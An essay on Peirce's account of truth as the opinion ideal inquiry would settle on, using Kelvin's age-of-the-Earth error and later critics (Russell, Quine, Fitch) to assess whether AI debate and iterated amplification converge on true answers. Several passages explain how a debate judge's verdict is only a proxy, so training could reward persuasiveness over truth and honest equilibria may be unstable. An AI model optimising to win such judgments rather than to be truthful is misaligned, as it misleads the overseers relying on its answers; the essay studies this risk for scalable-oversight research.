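# Truth as what ideal inquiry would settle on, and what AI debate and amplification settle on

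## What it means for an inquiry or a debate to settle on an answer

An inquiry settles on an answer when further investigation would no longer change it. The American philosopher Charles Peirce (1839–1914) explained truth as the opinion that investigators would finally agree on if they investigated far enough. Since about 2016, AI safety researchers have used a similar idea in proposed methods for getting answers from AI systems. In debate, two AI systems argue for rival answers in front of a human judge. In iterated amplification, developers train a model to imitate a person who can consult the current version of that model, then repeat the training with the new version. Researchers hope that both methods will settle on true answers, including some that the people in charge could not have worked out alone.

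Whether the hope is reasonable depends partly on mathematics and experiment, and partly on a much older dispute about how agreement relates to truth. The age of the Earth is a convenient example.

### How old is the Earth?

Scientists can't read the Earth's age directly from its rocks, because plate tectonics, the slow movement of the pieces of the Earth's outer shell, has recycled and destroyed the first ones. The United States Geological Survey's *Age of the Earth* puts the oldest rock at 4.03 billion years and the oldest single crystals at about 4.4 billion, which gives only a minimum age for the planet.

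The accepted age of the Earth, 4.54 billion years, comes from a longer chain of reasoning. Two kinds of uranium decay into two kinds of lead at different speeds, so the proportion between the two kinds of lead changes over time. Some iron meteorites have parts that contain no uranium, and those parts still have the starting proportion. Geologists assume that the Earth and the meteorites formed at the same time, and calculate how long the lead in the Earth's oldest ores must have taken to change from that proportion. They put the uncertainty at less than 1 percent.

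A community of inquirers reaches a figure like this by several methods. Some members date meteorites, others date Moon rocks, and others study lead ores. The more than 70 meteorites dated so far place the origin of the Solar System between 4.53 and 4.58 billion years ago. Peirce (1878), in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, described the same pattern in measurements of the speed of light. People using different methods get different results at first, but the results converge as each person improves their method. Nobody presides over this work, and it has no closing date, so anyone who finds a mistake in 2050 can reopen it.

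*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two debaters see a question, each give an answer, and take turns making short statements, after which a judge decides who won. The game is zero-sum. Suppose the question is the age of the Earth, and Alice answers 4.5 billion years while Bob answers 100 million. Bob has a good argument. He says the Earth began hot and has been cooling from the outside in, and as the cooled skin thickens, the temperature should rise more gently with depth. Measurements show it rising by about 36 degrees Celsius per kilometre, which he says is far too steep for a planet billions of years old. Alice replies that this follows only if the Earth is solid most of the way down. If the hot interior churns, it keeps carrying heat up to the underside of the skin, and the rise stays steep. Bob says the tides show the rock to be as rigid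 as steel. Alice agrees that it is rigid over a day, but says it may not be over a hundred million years. She produces a slab of shoemaker's wax, hard to the touch, through which lead bullets have sunk over a year.

The judge may not be able to follow the physics of heat, but can look at the wax. The wax shows that Bob can't infer "rigid always" from "rigid today", though it doesn't prove that rock flows. Bob now has to find a better reply or lose. The debaters follow one line of dispute down to something the judge can assess, without ever presenting the whole subject.

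One person could also try to answer the question by consulting copies of herself. The question is too big to answer in one sitting, so she asks one copy how old the oldest meteorites are, another whether the Earth formed along with them, and a third how fast uranium decays. Each copy can split its question and consult further copies. The copies pass their answers back up, and she combines them. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealised version, in which the consulting can go on without limit. This works only if the questions get smaller as they are passed down. If she passes the original question along unchanged, every copy does the same, and nobody works on it.

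### Truth and justified belief

Bob's argument comes from the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, and American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) describes what became of it. Kelvin put the Earth's age between 24 and 400 million years. A separate calculation of how long the Sun could have kept shining gave no more than 100 million, and the agreement between the two made Kelvin more confident. The measurements used in the Earth calculation were sound, because repeating it with the best modern values still gives 24 to 96 million years.

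The mistake was in an assumption, that the Earth's interior is rigid and uniform. John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, spotted it in 1894, failed to interest Kelvin in private, and published in the journal *Nature* the following year. Perry calculated that a solid lid 50 kilometres thick over a churning interior would fit the measured temperatures at any age up to 2 or 3 billion years. Even Alice's wax comes from this exchange. Kelvin used such wax in a demonstration on another subject, and Perry alluded to it on purpose. Hardly anyone took notice. (Many accounts blame Kelvin's error on ignorance of radioactivity, a source of heat inside the Earth. Adding that heat to the calculation leaves the result almost unchanged.)

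Kelvin had careful reasoning, good data and an independent check, and was still wrong by at least a factor of ten. His belief was justified but not true. Justification depends on what reasons someone has for a belief, while truth depends on how things are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a coin. If someone flips a coin and never checks how it landed, it may be true that it landed heads, although nobody can tell: "Not all truths are established truths." A man who feels sure, for no reason, that the coin will land tails may also turn out to be right, and then he has a true belief without justification.

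*John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth* (2007) describes geologists' opposition to Kelvin's figure as virtually unanimous, so it would be too strong to call the figure the settled opinion of the day. But the geologists had no answer to the calculation itself, and some of their own estimates were far too high. In 1867 the geologist Andrew Ramsay told Kelvin that geological history might well have run for ten billion years. If Alice and Bob held their debate in 1880, before Perry's critique, Alice would probably lose despite having the right answer, because she couldn't find the flaw in Bob's argument.

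### Limit, equilibrium and fixed point

"Settling" means something slightly different in each of the three procedures, and mathematics has a word for each.

A *limit* is a value that a sequence gets and stays as close to as we like, whether or not the sequence ever reaches it. The numbers 3, 3.1, 3.14, 3.141 and so on have π as their limit, though none of them equals π. Legg (2014), in *Charles Peirce's Limit Concept of Truth*, recounts that Peirce used this example, and reads the phrase "end of inquiry" in light of it, taking "end" to mean an aim rather than a finish. No finite stretch of a sequence determines its limit, since the sequence could match π for a million digits and then depart from it. Similarly, on Legg's reading of Peirce, however many people agree, their agreement doesn't guarantee that they are right.

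An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player in a game, such that no player gains by changing only their own. For example, if two drivers meeting on a narrow road both keep left, neither gains by switching sides alone. The same is true if both keep right. In a debate, the players are the two debaters. What they gain depends on the *judge*, the person or model that decides who won, so changing the judge may change the equilibrium.

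A *fixed point* is an input that a process returns unchanged. If you type any number into a calculator set to radians and keep pressing the cosine key, the display approaches 0.739085 and eventually stops changing. For the person with copies, the input and output are each a whole way of answering questions. A way of answering is a fixed point if she would answer every question the same way when allowed to consult it.

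### Does it come to rest, could it have rested elsewhere, and is it true?

These are the questions to ask about any procedure of this kind, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the others.

Some processes have no fixed point, meaning no value that they leave unchanged. Adding one is an example, because no number is one more than itself. Other processes have a fixed point but can move away from it, even when they start nearby. Squaring leaves 1 unchanged, but repeatedly squaring 1.1 gives numbers that grow without limit. Irving and colleagues raised a similar concern about debate. AI systems in training might learn to be honest, forget how to defend themselves against dishonesty, and then lose to the next dishonest opponent. An honest equilibrium could therefore exist without training ever staying near it.

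If a procedure could as easily have settled on a different answer, there is little reason to trust the one it settled on. Pressing the cosine key repeatedly leads to the same number from every start, but repeated squaring has two fixed points, 0 and 1, and a start at 0.9 drifts down to 0. The drivers also have two equilibria, and nothing about the road makes left more correct than right. Copies of a person can go badly wrong in this way. If she simply repeats whatever the copy tells her, "4.54 billion years" is a fixed point, but so is any wrong answer, and which one she ends up with depends entirely on where the process began.

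A debate can settle on a false answer. If the judge always finds Kelvin's calculation of the Earth's age convincing and never accepts Perry's objection, the debate could have a single equilibrium at 100 million years that is stable and easy to reach.

### Defining truth, and giving evidence of it

People who connect truth with settled opinion may mean that truth *consists in* settled opinion, or that settled opinion is good *evidence* of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) takes this distinction from the philosopher Richard Kirkham, who separated the search for the necessary and sufficient conditions for a statement to be true from the search for a characteristic, shared by most true statements, that people can use to judge what is probably true. Writers on truth have not always been clear about which they were looking for.

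The opinion that ideal inquiry would settle on could be evidence of truth, or it could be what makes something true. Litmus paper turning red is evidence of acid, but red ink can turn it red without any acid. In an election by simple plurality, by contrast, having the most valid votes is what winning consists in. If settled opinion relates to truth as votes relate to winning, it makes no sense to grant that ideal inquiry would settle on 4.54 billion years as the age of the Earth and then ask whether that is true. If it is more like litmus, the question always makes sense, even when the answer is almost certainly yes.

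Not everyone accepts a sharp line between defining truth and giving a test for it. William James, a pragmatist, linked truth with usefulness, and Bertrand Russell objected that calling a belief true is plainly a different thought from calling it useful. The same objection seems to apply to defining truth as what would survive all inquiry. A pragmatist could make the weaker claim that survival is only a test for truth, but a critic could then object that nobody can devise a test for a thing without first knowing what it is. Susan Haack replied on the pragmatists' behalf that they tied a word's meaning to its use, and so would never have agreed to separate the definition of truth sharply from the criteria for it.

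For practical purposes, much of this can stay unresolved, because the stronger claim was only about ideal inquiry. Peirce allowed that human perversity might lead everyone to accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the human race lasts, but he held that this would not make it the true opinion. The true opinion was the one investigation *would* lead to if it went far enough. A judge who reaches a verdict after ten statements has not taken investigation that far, so on both Peirce's view and Russell's, the verdict is at most evidence of what is true.

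The difference between a settled verdict and the truth matters when choosing what to reward an AI answerer for, since training pushes a system towards whatever earns the reward. In debate the reward is the judge's decision. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to pick the debater "who said the most useful true thing", but being right helps the debaters only so far as it gets them picked. A designer who treats the verdict as evidence of the truth, rather than as the truth itself, has to ask how good the evidence is, on which kinds of question, and whether it stays good once a capable system is training hard to produce it. The last question is the difficult one, because a reliable test can stop being reliable once someone profits from a particular result. The central claim that Irving and colleagues make for debate, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", is about the quality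 of this evidence, and they call it an empirical matter in any particular setting.

A designer can't reward a system for reaching the answer ideal inquiry would settle on, because rewards have to arrive during training and ideal inquiry has no set end. The philosopher Cheryl Misak, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concedes that if truth is what would stand up to indefinite inquiry, nobody can ever tell for certain which beliefs are true. The designer therefore always has to reward a proxy, and it is sensible to test that proxy first on questions whose answers are available from another source.

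A bad stand-in does more damage on some questions than on others. Irving and colleagues point out that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody can ever reveal the coin. If the judge has to pick a winner anyway, training rewards only persuasiveness. In a debate on the age of the Earth, a judge in 1880 who shared Kelvin's assumptions would have done worse. That judge would have consistently rewarded the answer of 100 million years and penalised an answer within 1 percent of today's figure.

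## Peirce, 1868 to 1911: truth as the opinion that inquiry would settle on

Peirce came to the subject of truth by asking what makes people stop inquiring. In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), he answers that they stop when doubt ends. Doubt and belief feel different, and they also lead people to act differently. A belief is a kind of habit. It doesn't make people act at once, but it settles how they will act when the occasion comes. In his example, the Assassins rushed to their deaths at their leader's command because they believed obedience would bring them everlasting happiness. If they had doubted this, they would have acted differently. Doubt is an uneasy state that people struggle to escape, and Peirce calls this struggle "inquiry".

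Peirce concludes that the only aim of inquiry is to settle opinion. A firm belief satisfies people whether or not it is true, even if they imagine that they want a true one, because everyone thinks their own beliefs are true. It follows that an inquiry requires a real doubt, and writing down a question is not enough to start one. Its premises only have to be free from actual doubt, not beyond all possible doubt.

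### Four ways of fixing belief

People who only want to stop doubting could pick an answer and stick to it, which Peirce calls the method of tenacity. For example, a friend once begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case its fallacies turned him against free trade. Peirce doesn't accuse such people of irrationality, since they never set out to be rational, and he grants that their faith may bring them peace of mind. The method fails because people live together and keep meeting others who think differently. Sooner or later it occurs to them that those opinions may be as good as their own.

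The problem then is how to fix belief for a whole community. Under the method of authority, an institution teaches the correct doctrines, keeps people from learning anything that might change their minds, and punishes dissenters. Peirce thought this had worked far better than tenacity, sometimes for very long periods, and that for most people there was perhaps no better method. But no institution can regulate opinion on every subject. Some people will notice that people in other countries and centuries have held very different doctrines, and that they themselves hold their beliefs only because of where they grew up.

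The a priori method does without the coercion. People talk matters over and come to believe whatever seems "agreeable to reason". Plato found it agreeable to reason that the distances between the celestial spheres should match the lengths of strings that sound in harmony. Someone else might prefer Kepler's theory, which fitted the spheres to the regular solids. The method gives them no way to decide who is right, and Peirce compares it to the development of taste, which follows fashion. In metaphysics, where the method is mainly used, opinion has swung between more material and more spiritual philosophies since the earliest times.

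In each case believers learn that something unconnected with the facts determined what they believe, and this makes some of them doubt again. Peirce therefore wants a method that makes belief depend on "some external permanency", something our thinking cannot affect, and he thinks science is that method. Its basic hypothesis is that there are real things whose properties don't depend on anyone's opinion, that these things affect our senses according to regular laws, and that anyone with enough experience who reasons enough about it will reach the one true conclusion.

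Peirce admits that he can't use the scientific method to prove the hypothesis it rests on. He replies that practising science at least doesn't lead people to doubt it, that everybody uses the method for many things, and that it has had great success in settling opinion. He adds that science is the only one of the four methods that a person can follow wrongly. A government's only test of whether it is suppressing heresy correctly is its own opinion, whereas a scientist can follow rules that further investigation would show to be wrong.

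The case against authority depends on how completely authorities control opinion. A more thorough institution, whose subjects knew of no other society, might settle opinion permanently, and nothing in the argument so far would make that opinion false. Near the end of the essay, Peirce gives a different kind of reason. He says that people want what they believe "to coincide with the fact", and that they have no grounds for expecting tenacity, authority or a priori reasoning to bring that about. He is now asking for more than a settled opinion, so he needs to explain what it means for an opinion to coincide with the fact.

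### The opinion "fated" to win agreement

He gave one two months later, in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*. The essay's rule for clarifying ideas is now known as the pragmatic maxim. We can understand a word by recognising examples of it or by defining it, but the highest grade of clearness comes from working out what practical effects we expect the thing it names to have. To call something hard, for instance, is to expect that many other substances won't scratch it.

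Peirce then applies the rule to reality. He starts with an ordinary definition: the real is whatever has the characters it has regardless of what anybody thinks they are. What happens in a dream isn't real in this sense, because it is whatever the dreamer dreamt, but it is a real fact that the person had the dream. Peirce accepts this definition but says it still leaves the idea unclear. Following his own rule, he asks what effects real things have, and answers that they cause beliefs. He expects investigators who start from opposite views to end up sharing the true belief, and this distinguishes belief in something real from belief in a fiction. The truth is the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", and the real is what that opinion represents. In a footnote, he explains that by "fated" he means only what is sure to come true: "We are all fated to die."

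Peirce himself raises the objection that if the real doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, it can't be the object of an opinion, even a final one. He replies that reality is independent of what you, I or any finite number of people think, though not necessarily of thought in general. He adds that nobody can choose the final opinion. If humanity died out in error and another species arose that was able and inclined to investigate, it would have to arrive at the same final opinion. On Legg's reading, truth still consists in agreement among inquirers, even though no actual agreement guarantees it.

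### Why he expected opinions to converge

Peirce relied partly on experience to correct false beliefs. He thought that even if he persuaded himself, and everyone who had seen it, that the inkstand on his table was an optical illusion, cameras, scales and new witnesses would eventually force people to recognise that it was real. Legg takes this as a second sense of "limit", a constraint on what people can go on believing.

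He also relied on a theorem, the law of large numbers, which Jacob Bernoulli first proved in 1713. Suppose a fraction *p* of the beans in a sack are black, and nobody knows *p*. Someone draws *n* beans at random, returning each one before drawing the next, and finds that a fraction *q* of the draws are black. For any margin of error *e*,

P(|*q* − *p*| ≥ *e*) ≤ 1 / (4*ne*²).

The chance of being wrong by five percentage points or more is at most 1 in 100 after 10,000 draws, and at most 1 in 10,000 after a million. The bound holds for any *p* and shrinks towards zero as the number of draws grows.

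Liszka (2019), in *Peirce's convergence theory of truth redux*, argues that Peirce's account of truth generalises from this theorem. From 1868 onwards, Peirce treated all reasoning that goes beyond its premises as a kind of sampling, or judging a whole by a part. He said the marvel of induction was that it corrects itself. If a sample gives the wrong ratio, more sampling will bring the estimate closer to the right one. In a 1902 application for Carnegie funding, he said it was mathematically impossible for induction to lead to a false conclusion if people persisted in it indefinitely. He thought this would hold even in a universe run by a malign power determined to make inductions go wrong.

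The theorem doesn't prove as much as Peirce claimed. It assumes that every bean has the same chance of coming up at every draw, which would be false if a malign power kept the black ones at the bottom of the sack. Peirce added the condition that people conduct the induction rightly, but then the guarantee helps only someone who already has reason to think that the sampling is fair.

The theorem also suits only some kinds of question, such as those about proportions or, with similar assumptions, repeated measurements. But more readings of the temperature underground would only have made Lord Kelvin more confident that the Earth was young, and would never have exposed his mistaken assumption that its interior was rigid.

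Peirce distinguished testing a theory from estimating a ratio. In quantitative induction, as he called it, an investigator estimates a proportion from a fair sample. In qualitative induction, the investigator draws as many predictions from a theory as practicable, tests them and weighs the results. Qualitative induction could have caught Kelvin's mistake, but the law of large numbers doesn't obviously apply to it, because there is no population of predictions to sample from. As Legg points out, Peirce himself denied that predictions are units, since one may be much more detailed than another.

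Investigators also can't test a theory that nobody has thought of. In 1901 Peirce wrote that they are bound to hope that they will guess the true explanation within some finite number of tries. In Kelvin's case, then, the mathematics applied to the temperature readings, but investigators could only hope that someone like John Perry would come along with a new explanation. Peirce didn't have the theorems that mathematicians and philosophers have since proved about when inquirers converge.

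### What the limit is a limit of

In a dictionary entry of 1901, Peirce said that scientists shouldn't put forward a proposition as exactly true. They hope its error will diminish indefinitely, as it does with successive approximations to π. This suits an answer like 4.54 billion years for the Earth's age, which has an uncertainty that better measurements can reduce. It suits yes-or-no questions less well, such as whether rock inside the Earth flows, because opinion can't get steadily nearer to "yes". Peirce's wording allows for both kinds of question, since he said that inquiry would either "reach some definite and fixed result" or approach one indefinitely. Opinion on a yes-or-no question would settle when it changed for the last time, though nobody alive then could be sure that it wouldn't change again.

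Peirce's account doesn't require a date on which science is complete. Legg distinguishes the claim that every question is eventually answered from the claim that there is a time when all questions have been answered. The first doesn't imply the second, just as everyone's having a loving father doesn't imply that one father loves everyone. Every question can eventually be answered even if new ones keep arising forever.

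Peirce's most careful example dates from 1900, and Liszka quotes it at length. Two people see a fire in the distance, and one asks whether it is about three miles away. Peirce says the question is about what would happen if someone fetched the standard yard from Westminster and laid it end to end until they reached the fire. If the answer is yes, they should count about 5,280 yards. If people did this a hundred times, the results would cluster around one number, and after a million trials they would cluster more tightly. But Peirce adds that after a billion trials the clustering might start to loosen. Anyone who tries to measure the distance very precisely hopes that this won't happen and that there is a value for the results to approach. So Peirce treated the existence of the limit as something to hope for, even for a simple length that could be measured any number of times.

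### From "will" to "would", and from a law to a hope

He had once been much more confident. In 1871, reviewing an edition of the philosopher George Berkeley's works, he wrote that people had already reached final agreement on many questions and that "on all it will be reached if time enough is given". In the 1878 essay he described the followers of science as "fully persuaded" that investigation would give one certain solution to every question it could deal with, and called this convergence a "great law".

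One difficulty with "will" is that humanity may die out first. Replying to the philosopher Josiah Royce in 1885, Peirce accepted that people might never reach the final opinion on a given question, "owing to a final extinction of intellectual life or for some other reason". He still thought that a question would almost certainly be answered if the human race lasted and cared enough about it. He tried to show this by induction, pointing out that directories, guidebooks, dictionaries and histories contain a vast number of settled facts, even after a hundredth are discarded as probably wrong. By his own standards this is a poor sample, because people fill such books with what has already been settled, so their contents are little evidence of what share of all questions ever get settled.

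Peirce had already used "would" in 1878, when he imagined a later species taking up the investigation, but he didn't then think that statements about what would happen had much factual content. Suppose a diamond forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything touches it. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* he says that it wouldn't be false to call that diamond soft, only awkward, because what would have happened in circumstances that never arose is not a question of fact. By 1901 he was relying on facts of this kind. The truth that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, he wrote, consists in the fact that further study forces the conclusion on us more and more strongly, "or would do so, if study were to go on forever".

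Late in life Peirce also said that he ought to have put it this way in 1878. Atkins (2018), in *Peirce on Truth as the Predestinate Opinion*, traces the change partly to his theory of the mind. The early Peirce held that all mental action is of the nature of a valid inference. If that were so, it would be natural to expect any mind that kept thinking about its experience to be heading for the truth, and to call the final opinion predestined. Peirce later rejected the theory. If thinking can simply go wrong, people might investigate for ever and get nowhere, so the definition needs a condition about how they investigate. (He was still remarking in 1911 that some people won't give up their beliefs whatever the evidence, and he took readiness to do so as the mark of a sane person.)

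Atkins also reports a later formula, on which truth is what people would believe if they could figure out the right method of inquiry. This is a much bigger concession than a change of verb, because in 1877 Peirce thought inquirers already had the right method and needed only time and persistence. On the later formula, they may still have to discover the method.

When Peirce revised the 1878 essay, he replaced "fully persuaded" with "animated by a cheerful hope" and "great law" with "great hope". He also narrowed the claim from every question that people could investigate to each question that they actually investigate. According to Liszka, the editors of Peirce's *Collected Papers* date these changes to 1893. In the same year, answering criticisms by Paul Carus, Peirce denied that he had ever called the community's agreement inevitable ("I confess I never anticipated that anybody would urge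 that"), which is hard to reconcile with what he had written in 1871.

Peirce held this hope before he proposed the "law" and kept it after he dropped the "law". Klemick's *Of Hopes and Hinges* quotes an 1869 paper in which Peirce says there is no evidence that the community of inquirers will always go on learning. He wrote that inquirers, like someone in a life-and-death struggle, can act rationally only on the hope of success.

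By 1901 Peirce was explaining the hope with a card game. Each player at whist has three cards left, and the player who has to lead can win the deciding trick only if the other cards lie in one particular way, so it is sensible to play as if they do. Peirce says logic supports this, but only as a hope, because the player's need has no effect on where the cards are. He adds that he might need $500 in the bank to cover cheques he had written, but he had never found that such a need affected his balance.

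Inquirers also need to hope only that the question they are investigating has an answer that inquiry can find. They don't have to suppose anything about unrelated questions. In 1896 Peirce added that they needn't even be very confident that their own question has such an answer.

Klemick compares two cases to show when a hope can justify years of work without evidence for the thing hoped for. Someone who holds one of the ten tickets in a lottery may reasonably hope to win, but would be foolish to put down a deposit on a mansion, since the deposit doesn't improve the odds. Peirce's general must capture a position or see his country ruined, and he can capture it only by planning as if there were a way to do so. Inquiry is like the general's case, because people who assume that a question has no answer won't look for one. But this kind of hope justifies only looking for an answer, and doesn't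 support whatever answer the inquirers have reached so far.

### Lost facts

Some events leave no trace. Legg discusses an example from the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, the statement that Winston Churchill sneezed twice more than Franklin Roosevelt on a certain date in 1941. The statement is surely either true or false. But if no investigation could ever find out which, there is no fated opinion about it, so by Peirce's definition there seems to be no truth about it either.

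Peirce saw the problem in 1878, when he asked about lost books and buried secrets, and over the years he gave several replies that don't fit together very well. One is that nobody can know that a fact is lost for good. The French philosopher Auguste Comte, asked for an example of something science could never discover, named the chemical composition of the stars, and soon afterwards the invention of the spectroscope made it possible to discover this. That is a good reason not to give up on a question, but it doesn't save the definition. As Klemick points out, Peirce needs to show that inquiry would recover every lost truth, and he has shown only that we can't rule out recovering any particular one. Comte's example also differs from Smart's, because starlight already carried the evidence and astronomers lacked only an instrument to read it, while nobody knows of any comparable signal from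 Churchill's sneezes.

Peirce also replied in the 1878 essay that the question hardly matters. Whether a stone at the bottom of the ocean, in complete darkness, is brilliant has more to do with how we arrange our language than with what we mean, and someone may fish the stone up tomorrow. He treated the diamond in the cotton in much the same way, but he could no longer give this reply once he began to rely on facts about what would happen.

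At times Peirce accepted the consequence. In 1885 he wrote that "an unknowable reality is nonsense". In 1905 he said that if opinion on some question would never settle, however favourable the circumstances, the question has no true answer. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which discusses a book on Peirce by Robert Lane, mentions that late in life he came to think of reality as having gaps. This is consistent with his definition of truth, but hard to believe about how often Churchill sneezed that day. If only one diary recorded the number, burning the diary wouldn't change how often he sneezed.

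Replacing "will" with "would" solves the problem of inquiries that stop too early. If humanity dies out in 2100, a question that people would have answered in 2200 still has a true answer. The change doesn't help when the evidence is gone, because an inquiry that starts with no traces of an event could go on forever without finding any.

A defender of Peirce could extend the condition to cover someone standing next to Churchill that day, who would have counted correctly. But that observer would be making a different investigation, at the right place and time, rather than carrying the original one further. The only reason to expect the observer to reach a particular number is that Churchill sneezed that many times. The number of sneezes then explains the opinion, whereas Peirce wanted the opinion to explain what it is for something to be real. The coin that nobody ever reveals, which Irving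 and colleagues warned against debating, raises the same difficulty on a small scale.

### Was Peirce defining truth?

Lost facts are less of a threat to Peirce's account if he didn't mean to define truth. The philosopher Christopher Hookway reads him as describing what people commit themselves to when they call a claim true. Someone who asserts that Churchill sneezed more than Roosevelt is committed to expecting that a long and careful enough inquiry would confirm it. If no inquiry could, asserting it would be rash, but there might still be a fact of the matter. Cheryl Misak similarly holds that the consequences we expect from a claim are only part of its meaning, and in some of her work she denies that Peirce was giving a strict definition. Liszka describes both Hookway and Misak as thinking that Peirce settled for a regulative principle, which guides inquiry without predicting how it will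 end.

Peirce's writings support this. He accepted the ordinary dictionary definition of truth as the correspondence of a representation with its object, and offered the final opinion as a further kind of clarification. As late as 1910 he insisted that such clarification could not replace definition.

Klemick thinks other passages point more strongly the other way. In 1906 Peirce asked what the "correspondence" consists in, and answered that truth is nothing more or less than the last result to which the right way of thinking would carry us. In 1908 he wrote that truth consists in the satisfaction people would find if they pushed inquiry to its ultimate end. On this reading Peirce never gave up the definition, but became less confident that, for any given question, something meets it. He made the same distinction in a 1908 letter to Lady Welby, telling her he was not saying that there is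 any belief a person would come to by carrying inquiry far enough: "I only say that that alone is what I call Truth".

Liszka objects that Misak and Hookway present the hope as having too little support. Peirce thought the law of large numbers supported it, along with the many truths science had already established, and he made his boldest claim for induction in 1902, well after the supposed retreat. Wilson (2018), in *Peirce's hypothesis of the final opinion*, similarly treats the thesis of a final opinion as empirical. This is persuasive for quantities that people can measure repeatedly, but less so for theories like Kelvin's, where correction depends on somebody noticing a bad assumption.

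Klemick's reading of Peirce seems better, because the letter to Lady Welby is hard to explain otherwise. Hookway's version is easier to defend, since it lets Churchill have sneezed a definite number of times, but it makes settled opinion evidence of truth again rather than its definition. Klemick thinks Peirce did mean to define truth, but he rejects the definition because of lost facts. He argues that Peirce didn't need it, since the hope that a question has a discoverable answer is enough to justify looking for one.

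## 1939 to 2003: objections to the definition, and its revision by Putnam, Habermas and Wright

Bertrand Russell attacked Peirce's definition in 1939, in an essay on the pragmatist John Dewey. Russell argued that if truth is the opinion people ultimately agree on, it depends on what the last man on Earth thinks. That man will presumably be busy keeping warm and finding food, so his opinions are unlikely to be wiser than ours. This is a good argument against anyone who identifies truth with whichever opinion comes last. But Legg replies that Peirce meant an idealised continuation of inquiry, which the last man isn't carrying out.

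Russell also made fun of Peirce's remark that a proposition can be true only if it doesn't claim to be exactly true. He said this would make Epimenides, the Cretan who reputedly called all Cretans liars, the only sage. The joke works if Peirce meant that every statement is slightly false. But a statement that includes its margin of error can be entirely true, such as a geologist's statement that the Earth is 4.54 billion years old, give or take 1 percent.

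Russell's more serious complaint was about the reasons for expecting agreement at all. He asked whether Peirce was generalising from the history of research, expressing optimism about human nature, making a prophecy, or describing what would happen if scientists grew continually cleverer. He thought Peirce was making a "very rash assertion" on any of these readings.

Peirce's letter to Lady Welby contains a reply to Russell, since Peirce could define truth without claiming that anything meets the definition. But almost everyone thinks there is a true answer to how far away a fire is. By Peirce's definition, they are right only if repeated measurements would converge, so if they use the definition, they have to make the assertion Russell considered rash, at least about that question. Peirce later held that inquirers only hope for convergence. This avoids the assertion, but it means they can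 also only hope that there is a true answer.

### Quine: no distance between theories, and no single best theory

The American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine made two objections in *Word and Object* (1960). One concerns the word "limit". We can find how far a number is from a limit by subtraction, but nobody has said how to subtract one theory from another. Quine concluded that "nearer than" is meaningful for numbers but not for theories, and that talk of theories approaching a limit therefore sounds more precise than it is.

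Peirce's defenders have given different answers, which Legg reviews. Robert Almeder suggested that the probability that a proposition is correct approaches a limit of 1. Peter Skagestad conceded that the idea is vague but thought the vagueness useful, since the idea becomes exact in sciences that measure quantities and can stay loose in others. Legg argues that scientists can compare two theories without measuring how far either is from the truth. A theory is nearer to the truth than another if it contains everything in the other, plus a hypothesis that correctly predicts something new. Even false predictions needn't count against it much. Copernicus's theory implied that Venus should appear to change size considerably over the year, which nobody could see at the time, but astronomers who valued the theory's new successes were right to keep working on it.

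Comparisons like these don't define a limit. The numbers 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on get nearer to 2 at every step, but they never get within 1 of it. Theories could likewise keep improving forever and still stay far from the truth.

Cheryl Misak gives up the idea that inquiry steadily approaches the truth, because inquiry can go badly wrong for generations, and says that Peirce needs only eventual consensus. Legg objects that this overrides passages in which Peirce plainly talks about approximation. Misak's reading is still the best answer to Quine, because inquiry can reach a final opinion whether or not the earlier opinions were getting closer to it.

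Quine's other objection is harder to answer. He saw no reason to think that all the sensory evidence people could ever gather would fit one theory better than every possible rival. If two theories tied for best, there would be no single opinion that inquiry would settle on. Newton's physics, for example, predicts the same observations whether the whole universe is at rest in absolute space or moving through it at a steady speed, so two physicists who disagreed about this could never settle it by collecting evidence.

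By Peirce's maxim, if the two theories lead us to expect exactly the same practical effects, they have the same meaning and the physicists have nothing to disagree about. But rival theories could also arise because people learn things in a different order or start from different assumptions. In *Minimalism, Deflationism, Pragmatism, Pluralism* (2001), the British philosopher Crispin Wright points out that what counts as evidence depends on what someone already believes. A flash of grey in the woods suggests a squirrel to someone who thinks they are in New Jersey, and a wood pigeon to someone who thinks they are in Scotland. Two communities with different background theories might interpret every new observation differently, and each might reach ideal conditions with beliefs that contradict the other's.

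Legg replies that investigators who expect a single answer are more likely to find whatever truth there is, but this doesn't show that the two communities would end up agreeing.

### Fitch's proof

Suppose that on 1 May 1900 a certain house contained an even number of books, and that nobody counted them before the owner sold them. Anyone in the house that day could have found out that the number was even. The longer statement "The number was even, and nobody ever knows that it was" is also true, but nobody could know it. Anyone who knew it would know that the number was even, which would make the second half of the statement false.

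In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a proof that uses statements like this against the claim that every truth is knowable. In the proof, K*p* means "somebody at some time knows that *p*", and ◇ means "it is possible that".

1. Assume that every truth is knowable. For any *p*, if *p* is true, then ◇K*p*.
2. Assume also that there is a truth nobody ever knows. Call it *p*, so that "*p* and not K*p*" is true.
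3. Since "*p* and not K*p*" is a truth, step 1 implies that somebody could know it: ◇K(*p* and not K*p*).
4. Suppose somebody did know it. Anyone who knows that two things are both true knows each of them, so K*p*, and also K(not K*p*).
5. Nobody can know something false, so K(not K*p*) implies not K*p*. But step 4 also gave K*p*, which is a contradiction.
6. It is therefore impossible for anyone to know "*p* and not K*p*", which contradicts step 3.
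7. If every truth is knowable, then, there can't be a truth that nobody ever knows. For every truth, somebody at some time knows it.

The conclusion is absurd, as the books show. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), Fitch learned the argument in 1945 from an anonymous referee, whom researchers identified sixty years later as the logician Alonzo Church. Fitch was working on a theory of value and apparently didn't find the result paradoxical. The argument became an objection to theories of truth after W. D. Hart and Colin McGinn rediscovered it in 1976.

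Some philosophers reject the logic of the last step. Timothy Williamson pointed out in 1982 that the contradiction shows only that no truth is unknown. To conclude that every truth is known, we have to cancel a double negative and move from "it is not the case that nobody knows *p*" to "somebody knows *p*". Intuitionistic logic, which ties truth to proof, doesn't allow this. A philosopher who adopts it can say both that there are no unknown truths and that not all truths are known.

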